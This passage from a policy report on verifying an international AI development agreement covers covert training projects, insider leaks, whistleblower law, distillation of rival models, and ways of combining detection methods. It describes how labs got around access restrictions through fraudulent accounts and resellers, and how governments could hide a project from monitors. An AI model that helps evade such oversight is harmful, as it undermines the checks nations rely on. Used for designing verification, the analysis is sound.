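Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing their fission results openly, but AI companies publish selectively. Toner (2026) runs a research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner said that companies share information about their progress when and how it suits them, and described a large stock of privately held training techniques. It is normal for a leading company to publish nothing about its newest method.

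A verifier could follow individual researchers instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people specialize in a certain training method and that about 20 of them, give or take four, stop publishing in an ordinary year. If a covert project recruits ten who would otherwise have kept publishing, the number rises to about 30, which is high enough to notice. But a single company that tightens its publication policy could stop 50 people from publishing at once, and outsiders might not know why.

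An agreement could make a halt in publication useless as a sign of covert work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict large training runs and research on better AI algorithms. Papers on those subjects should then stop everywhere, whether or not anyone is cheating. Verifiers would have to use job advertisements, professional profiles and conference lists to find out where the former authors now work. If forty of them had moved to one obscure institute, that would need an explanation. A careful government could hide such a move by officially keeping them in their old posts and having them publish minor results.

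Hiring records may also become less useful as AI does more of the work. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an opinion essay, describes a hypothetical company that replaces many of its researchers with AI systems. The company could move those researchers to other teams, or say that it wanted a smaller, more talented staff. Neither would look unusual in the technology industry.

### Who would know about a secret project

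Someone has to buy the chips, wire the building, install the cooling, keep the servers running, collect training data, write the software, pay the bills and guard the door. Some of these people work for outside suppliers. If each of them has some chance of talking, the chance of keeping the secret falls quickly as the project grows:

chance that nobody talks = (1 − yearly chance that one person talks)^(people × years)

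The table applies this to a two-year project, with invented probabilities.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance per year of talking | If each has a 0.1% chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% |

A project of 500 people is almost certain to leak in one column and has a fair chance of staying secret in the other, so the result depends on a probability that nobody knows. Past programs are a poor guide to it, because any that stayed secret are missing from the record. The ones that came to light are also hard to interpret, because a program can leak to a rival government and still look secure to everyone else. Soviet intelligence knew about the American bomb project years before the American public did.

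The formula also treats everybody as equally informed. An electrician at a data center knows that it uses a lot of power, but probably not what the chips are computing. Researchers are the main people who could report a forbidden training run, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that their number could shrink the most. It envisions a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers. The company can monitor these AI workers completely and erase their memories, and they cannot leave work and talk to a journalist. The company could also use AI to watch its human employees' computers and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

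This is speculation, and the essay itself says a secret project of this sort is somewhat unlikely, but its arithmetic is sound. Under the table's higher assumption about how likely people are to talk, cutting the number who know from 500 to 20 makes a leak unlikely instead of nearly certain.

People may not believe an insider who does talk. According to the essay, the public could dismiss a researcher who announces that an AI can now speed up research dramatically, because people in the industry make such claims all the time. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's logs, its research output or a large volume of internal correspondence. The reader added that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would trust a real one.

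Verifiers could use an insider's report as analysts used the exiles' tip about Natanz. If the report gives an address, they can check the claim against electricity records, images of the building or chip sales. This works better for a hidden data center than for a forbidden experiment on legal chips, where the insider's documents might be the only evidence.

### Protecting people who report

Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that existing whistleblower laws leave most AI whistleblowing unprotected because they focus on outright illegal activity. These laws may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but legal project. Toner said the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed by Senator Chuck Grassley, would be a significant improvement.

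California already has a narrower law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. The draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. A company could therefore exceed the 10^24 limit almost a hundredfold without the California law covering its staff.

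An agreement could close part of this gap fairly easily by requiring each country to write the treaty's limits into its own law. A secret training run would then be illegal, and ordinary whistleblower protection would be more likely to apply. This would help most when a company was hiding the project from its own government.

When a government violates a treaty, the whistleblower's employer, the police and the courts are all on the government's side, so domestic law offers little protection. A closed state can also punish the whistleblower's relatives. The whistleblower may have to leave the country before speaking. Outsiders learned of the scale of the Soviet germ weapons program from defectors, years after the Sverdlovsk epidemic.

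The draft agreement nevertheless depends heavily on insiders. It lists whistleblowers as one way to locate chips, and relies on them and on interviews to verify the research ban. It has few alternatives for verifying that ban, because a small team can work on algorithms with little hardware. For this to work in a closed state, other countries would probably have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and interviewers would need to meet scientists without an official in the room. A government that intends to cheat has a strong reason to refuse private interviews, and refusing would be some evidence of cheating if other countries had accepted them.

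### What a released model gives away

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it, much as biologists tested whale meat from Japanese shops. They can learn most from an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The files show how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, the model has. A common rule of thumb then gives the size of the training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training data

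The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. In its technical report, the company said V3 had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Those figures give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training. The draft agreement puts DeepSeek's R1, which builds on V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit the agreement proposes.

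DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. At an H100's peak speed, 2.8 million hours would allow about 10^25 FLOP. V3 would have needed a third of that, and training runs commonly achieve a third of peak speed, so the figures are consistent.

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American critics argued that the company must have had many more chips than its reported cost of $5.6 million suggested, perhaps including smuggled ones. Examining the model could not settle this, because about 2,000 chips running for two months or 20,000 running for six days could have produced files that look the same. DeepSeek's figure also left out earlier research and experiments, which can use a lot of computing power without leaving any trace in the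 final model. The number of parameters is the only figure outsiders can check directly, and they have to take the amount of training data largely on trust.

If a model is surprisingly good, its developer may have had a hidden stock of chips, used better methods, or learned from someone else's model.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also distill a competitor's model by buying access like any other customer and saving the answers. The teacher's owner has already paid for much of the computing that makes those answers useful, so the size of the student's own training run understates the computing behind the student.

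In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each reported that Chinese companies were doing this to them. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude.

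Anthropic had found the evidence in its own records. Supposedly unrelated accounts sent similar prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their activity. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

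The MiniMax case matters most for detecting covert projects because it revealed training that was still under way. Outsiders cannot test an unfinished model, but MiniMax had been sending millions of messages to a foreign company. A covert project that distilled foreign models would risk discovery in the same way.

Accusations grew over the year. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave these counts for five of them.

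| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total works out to about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average.

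The September report also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It reported almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, and similar conduct by DeepSeek. If this is true, a verifier who tests a model through its website may be testing another company's product. Downloading the model and running it avoids this problem, but that is possible only for open-weight models.

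Developers can stay out of a rival's records by buying its models' answers from third parties. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax had set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the conversations. Uren describes a large gray market in which resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, a discount they fund partly by selling the customers' conversations to AI developers. Most of those customers are not distilling anything, so a distiller can hide its requests among theirs.

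### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions the way other scientists checked the CFC-11 measurements. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. Still, it named specific methods, dates and account numbers, and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own systems. Chinese developers very probably did carry out large-scale distillation, but how much it helped them is much less certain.

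US security agencies took the strongest position in a joint advisory that September. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omitted the true cost of the distilled data. But Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Distillation can replace some stages of training, but it cannot copy a whole model.

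Some of the agencies' dates are impossible. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions.

The case against Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar problem. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so the company must have trained a new model "in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts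 called the accusations political or reckless and said that a model's output is not copyrighted.

Xian's reply is weaker than it sounds. Uren reported that Anthropic was restoring customers' access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls on it, so some people must have had access earlier. But Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios either. It says that Moonshot mainly used Opus, a less powerful Claude model, and that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved a model as advanced as Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The security agencies repeated the claim about K3 that month without publishing evidence.

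### What the accused said and what followed

The companies said very little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, reported that in September Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry outside office hours. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

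It is also unclear whether the companies broke any rule besides Anthropic's terms of service. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission that distillation might or might not violate American laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage. Uren writes that in June the Commerce Department was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

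The American companies acted on their own. Anthropic closed accounts, blocked suspicious requests and began showing only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training. By late November, these defenses and new US rules on overseas data centers were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Because the two measures took effect so close together, the delays do not show which one mattered more, or therefore how much Chinese developers relied on distillation.

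### A model that nobody outside can test

All of this evidence comes from developers that wanted customers. A covert project can keep its model private, leaving nothing to download and no website to query. If it also avoids using foreign models, it leaves no trace in their owners' records.

Developers working legally already keep some of their best work private. Toner notes that leading companies use AI models for their own research, sometimes before releasing them. Lohn gave the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not offered to the general public, and said China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models. The best public model is therefore only a lower limit on what a developer has, even when the developer isn't hiding anything illegal.

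*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests looking for an unreleased model by comparing a company's computing capacity with what it needs to serve its customers. A large surplus might mean the company is running such a model. According to the essay, this comparison would be very difficult, because outsiders would need to know how much computing each answer takes and how many answers the company provides. The company could also serve its customers with a small, efficient model and use the computing power it saves for the secret one.

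## Building a detection and response system for an AI agreement

A careful government could probably hide a small AI project from any one of the methods in the last three sections. An agreement would have to combine several of them and specify in advance how to respond to each finding. But nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026).

### Recording the baseline first

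The scientists who noticed the extra CFC-11 had decades of measurements for comparison, but they never knew exactly how much old foam was still leaking. Chips made before an AI agreement begins would cause a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of these chips to come under monitoring when their owners declare them at the start of the agreement. Investigators would have to search for the rest.

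*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare both which large clusters they own and how they use them. Declaring ownership is less sensitive, because a list of data centers doesn't help a competitor build a better model. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

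Outsiders should start collecting data well before the negotiations, because a government that expects limits has a reason to stockpile or hide chips early, as Huawei stockpiled memory before American export restrictions took effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they see how much strategic power AI could bring. Analysts could find changes by comparing later satellite images, sales records and staff lists with those collected before governments reach that stage.

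The two sides could also test their methods together. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring network. AI is changing too quickly for such a long process, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin as unofficial exercises. For example, each country could hide a cluster of known size and see whether the other's analysts found it. After enough rounds, the negotiators would have a measured detection rate.

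### How small a project must the system find?

How much verification is enough is partly a political judgment, as it was when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley expects the same argument over AI, because opponents of an agreement can cite any imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

Existing proposals differ widely in the scale of computing they cover. Baker and colleagues cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The draft agreement would allow no more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the largest run the draft permits. Three such clusters sharing the work could finish in about 20 months, so even this strict limit is not much lower than it needs to be.

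Any size the parties choose will become outdated. According to the draft agreement, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10,000 chips to reach today would take about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can find many 10,000-chip sites but would probably miss a site with 1,100.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as AI development requires fewer chips, the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of an agreement. Inspectors can still check each chip at a known data center, and verifiers can still follow each new chip from the factory. The draft agreement restricts research on better training methods to slow the decline in the number of chips needed. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular AI ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to gain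 time to prepare defenses.

A limit on training can also miss improvements that come from sources other than training. Daley notes that some models become more capable when they use more computing power to answer a question, which requires no new training run.

### Who collects the data

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that AI proposals often mix up. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, while in arms control, countries check whether their rivals are keeping an agreement. For AI, electricity records are much more useful to a government checking its own companies than to one checking a rival.

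In the draft agreement, a council initially made up of the United States and China makes the decisions, and a technical body coordinates the checks. Both countries also run their own checks. Daley suggests a jointly governed secretariat that would receive limited records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site if it found a discrepancy.

The accused country is more likely to trust an international body, but that body would depend on others for tips. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and that giving an international agency the power to spy would create new risks for its members. The practical arrangement is probably the one that worked at Natanz, where outsiders supplied the tip and the agency's inspectors checked it.

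The secretariat would also need its own measurements, so that members would not have to take one government's word, as they largely must over Lop Nur. The agreement should say that outside measurements count as evidence, because under the Montreal Protocol they could not replace a country's own figures.

Publishing data lets other people find mistakes, as the two CFC-11 networks did for each other. But a detailed description of a detection method also helps cheaters avoid it. Baker and colleagues suggest making some details public and keeping others secret. For instance, the secretariat could publish its list of large data centers and the error rates of its methods, but keep tips and its exact alarm settings secret.

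### Adding up weak methods

Suppose that chip records, electricity data, insiders, satellite images and foreign intelligence each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a certain covert project. These numbers are invented. If the five methods succeed or fail independently, the project stays hidden only when all of them miss it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is one method's chance of success. For five methods at 30 percent, the result is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent.

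In practice, several methods may fail for the same reason. A government running a covert project could falsify both the chip records and the electricity data, and frighten insiders into silence. That would leave only satellites and foreign intelligence, with a combined chance of detecting the project of 1 − 0.7^2, or 51 percent.

The figure falls even if no method fails completely. Suppose half of covert projects are careless and half careful, and each method catches 55 percent of the careless ones and 5 percent of the careful ones. Each method still catches 30 percent overall, but together they catch 98 percent of careless projects and only 23 percent of careful ones.

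| Five methods that each average 30% | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| They succeed or fail independently | 83% |
| Half of all projects are careful | 60% |
| All five depend on the same clue | 30% |

A government that has decided to break a treaty will probably be careful, so the 23 percent may be the most relevant number here.

A cheater can also choose between building a secret data center and running forbidden training in a declared one while lying about the work. Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheater picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the system is only about as good as its coverage of that route. If the five methods had an 83 percent chance of exposing a secret data center but only a 20 percent chance of exposing misuse of a declared one, the system's real detection rate would be about 20 percent.

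Evading one detection method can make another more likely to succeed. A project could hide from satellites by putting its data center underwater, but few companies have ever built data centers there. Baker and colleagues note that the project might have to hire one of these companies, whose employees could reveal it.

### When to ask and when to inspect

The 83 percent figure counts a project as found if a single method raises the alarm. But each method also raises false alarms. If each does so at 2 percent of innocent sites, and the errors are unrelated, a search of 1,000 innocent sites gives these results:

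| Alarms required | Chance of catching the real project | Innocent sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 96 |
| At least two | 47% | 4 |
| At least three | 16% | 0.1 |

No government would accept 96 pointless inspections, but requiring three alarms would let most cheaters escape. Instead of setting one standard for every response, the agreement can attach milder responses to weaker evidence. One alarm could lead to a question, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and two could justify a challenge inspection.

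Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly burdensome steps for responding to ambiguous findings. The verifier would begin by asking for clarification, then investigate the suspect site or organization more intensively. It could next demand more intrusive access, such as letting inspectors read code they would normally never see. In an emergency, it could require the country to shut down some or all of its declared AI clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be expensive and would not affect undeclared clusters.

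They also suggest partial penalties when the evidence remains ambiguous. Otherwise, a country could commit many small violations that are each too uncertain to punish but together amount to a large one.

These steps could fit together as follows.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One unexplained anomaly | A written question with a short deadline, and closer remote observation |
| Two unrelated anomalies, or an answer that doesn't fit the evidence | A challenge inspection |
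| Strong signs that a forbidden run is under way | A temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster |
| A refused or delayed inspection | Treatment as a breach |
| A confirmed breach | The penalties set in the agreement |

Refusing an inspection should count as a breach, because otherwise a guilty government would do best by keeping inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification already lets inspectors presume a violation when a state won't cooperate.

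If a company broke the rules, the other parties would want to know whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations that occur on their territory or chips. Governments and providers should normally learn of a violation sooner than a foreign verifier would, so a failure to report would suggest they were complicit. It could also mean a regulator was incompetent, so the accused government should get a chance to act against the company before penalties begin.

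### Would the penalty deter anyone?

Daley thinks the parties should agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, such as more inspections or lost access to each other's markets. The draft agreement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and allows countries to escalate to disrupting the offending project. Baker and colleagues list similar measures, ranging from breaching the agreement in return to cyberattacks and military strikes. All of these measures also hurt the country that imposes them, so their main purpose is to discourage cheating.

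Whether they succeed depends on what the cheater expects to win and lose. Cheating pays on average if

chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

Since the chance of escaping is 1 minus the chance of being caught, this simplifies to

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Parshall takes this condition from *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton John Canty.

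Suppose a covert project would bring a gain of 10, in whatever units the government uses, and the penalty is 40. The critical value is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, so even a single method with a 30 percent chance of detection would deter the project. If the gain were 1,000 and the penalty still 40, the critical value would be 1,000 ÷ 1,040, or 96 percent. Five independent methods at 30 percent each wouldn't be enough to deter the project, which would take at least ten.

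The chance of detection also determines how large a gain a penalty can deter. An 83 percent chance of being caught deters a project whose gain is up to about five times the penalty. At 60 percent, the limit is one and a half times the penalty, and at 23 percent, the rate for careful projects, it is less than a third of the penalty.

How much a government could gain from a covert AI project is therefore crucial, and people disagree widely about it. According to the draft agreement, whoever controlled a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, might have unrivaled economic and military power. But its main argument is that nobody knows how to control one, and that building one too soon could kill everyone. A leader who believed that would see little to gain from cheating, while one who expected to keep control of the AI might accept almost any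 penalty.

The penalty deters a cheater only if it expects other countries to impose it. If the government in the first example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they will impose the penalty of 40, its expected penalty is 20 and the critical value rises from 20 to 33 percent. The earlier cases give a cheater some reason to doubt that it will be penalized, since the Montreal Protocol's members never penalized China over CFC-11 and have done very little about HFC-23.

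Verifiers can sometimes make detection more likely with a reasonable amount of extra work. In Parshall's calculation of random inspections for small clusters, raising the target chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 1.4 times as many visits. But this applies to inspectors who can enter the sites. More satellite images won't help much if the chips are inside an ordinary-looking building.

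The condition also assumes that a project gets nothing if it is caught. That is roughly true if inspectors stop a training run halfway, but a government caught after the run has finished may already have copied the model and can keep using it. It then gets the gain either way, and cheating pays if

chance of being caught × penalty < gain

With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 40, cheating would pay even if discovery were certain.

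### Finding a project before it finishes

Past investigations were very slow by this standard. In all six cases compared earlier, there was still no public evidence of who was responsible two years after the breach began. Intelligence agencies may sometimes have known sooner.

There is a limit to how long a training run can usefully last, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it. Parshall uses this formula, from earlier work by Epoch AI:

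longest worthwhile run, in years = 1 ÷ (growth in chips + growth in methods + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. At current rates, the computing performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the efficiency of training methods by a factor of 3, and spending by a factor of 3.5. The logarithms add up to about 2.7, and dividing one year by that sum gives a longest worthwhile run of about 4.5 months. Parshall assumes that a strict agreement would slow yearly growth to 6 percent for computing performance per dollar, 50 percent for training methods and 3 percent for spending. The sum then falls to 0.49, and the longest worthwhile run rises to about two years.

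Slower progress would give investigators more than five times as long to find a run, but the project could also do the same work over a longer period with fewer chips. The table shows how many H100s a run needs and how much power they would draw, using the same assumptions as before about their speed and electricity use. Parshall assumes a faster number format, which would halve these figures.

| Training run | Finished in 4.5 months | Finished in two years |
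|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,100 chips, 3.4 megawatts | 390 chips, 0.6 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 21,000 chips, 34 megawatts | 3,900 chips, 6 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 210,000 chips, 340 megawatts | 39,000 chips, 63 megawatts |

Satellites would have a good chance of finding the 10^26 run if it had to finish in 4.5 months. Spread over two years, the run could fit in a site below 10 megawatts, where image searches start to fail. A strict agreement would therefore have to rely more on chip records, insiders and inspections, but it would also give those methods more time to work.

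Investigators have more time to discover a covert project if it has to build its own data center. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have operated, and Iranian exiles exposed Natanz while Iran was still building it. Investigators would not get this early warning if a project put its chips in an existing building.

If a training run lasts only 4.5 months, the steps after detection matter as much as detection itself. Iran postponed the IAEA's visit to Natanz by about two months, nearly half the length of such a run. Allowing a month for each letter and reply could easily use up the rest. The parties would have to set deadlines of days in the agreement and keep inspectors ready to travel.

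Analysts would also need to process the data as it arrived, which nobody did with the CFC-11 readings from Gosan. Daley recommends monitoring chips continuously during training and setting up a rapid process for challenges. Daley writes that a system can't serve as a warning if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### The case for watching from a distance

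The best argument for remote detection is that it can deter cheating without finding every chip. A government planning a large covert project needs tens of megawatts, thousands of chips that somebody else may have counted, and many people who keep quiet. It cannot know which satellites, informants or intercepted messages its rival has. If it sees even a 50 percent chance of discovery, it will cheat only when the gain is larger than the penalty.

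A smaller project reduces some of these risks, but it also has less computing power and usually less to gain. Spreading the chips across many buildings involves more people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one visit a year from a hardware technician, in addition to the electricians, internet providers and building staff who might notice something odd.

Remote detection is also much easier to agree on. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. A country has to reveal enough to reassure its rival, but this "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. Inspectors at an AI data center could learn how fast the country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. Satellites reveal less, and they pass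 overhead whether or not there is a treaty.

More access could make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a loop in which a country restricts what inspectors see because it fears spying. The restriction leaves more doubt about compliance, and politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis by AI could make this worse, because it might let an analyst work out a laboratory's research schedule from records that look harmless today.

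Panda warns that governments find it hard to stop planning for the worst case when a technology could have enormous consequences, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. On this view, an imperfect remote system that governments will accept may be better than a thorough one they will reject.

### The case for access to chips and sites

The opposing argument is that a forbidden run inside a declared data center looks much the same from outside as a legal one. Harack and colleagues say that countries have no reliable way to learn in detail what computations a rival is running, so unilateral methods are "of limited use" for checking rules about those computations. They judge that such rules can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious work, if both sides cooperate.

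Remote methods are also least effective against the kind of project a careful government would choose. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if analysts used them well. Their six main methods include security features in chips, devices attached to the chips, interviews, protected whistleblowers, and national intelligence, which is the only one that may work without the suspected state's cooperation.

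In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centers, because improved training methods let many small sites train a model together. They say physical inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras, while most of the more sophisticated technology needs years of development. The draft agreement likewise assumes that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

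Governments have accepted intrusive checks before. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

Supporters of access hope that inspectors can verify compliance in AI without seeing secrets, as inspectors at a factory gate did. Daley calls this "filterability," which means separating the evidence of compliance from the rest of the data so that the inspected country can check what the inspectors take away. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing center that both sides have examined. The inspected company would send its code and data there for testing, and only a yes or no would leave. Nobody has yet shown that this would be secure against a hostile government.

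### Which side is right depends on the rule

The two arguments are partly about different violations. The case for remote detection is convincing for a hidden site that draws tens of megawatts, if the government behind it expects only a moderate gain. It is weak for forbidden work in a declared data center and for a slow project that stays below 10 megawatts. Rivals could not realistically enforce a 16-chip limit on each other from outside.

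Inspectors can enter only the buildings they know about, so they would still need satellites, chip records or an informant to find an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips partly for this reason, but locating the chips that already exist would take time.

A less ambitious agreement would need less access. Daley considers a pact between the United States and China that would allow large training runs as long as each side declared them in advance and let the other monitor them. Cheating would gain a country only secrecy, since it could do the same training openly. By the deterrence condition, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain is smaller, so the two countries might be able to rely largely on remote methods to find undeclared runs.

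Daley doubts that even this would attract a country that was ahead and expected its lead to become permanent. Early warning would help its rival catch up, so the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring.
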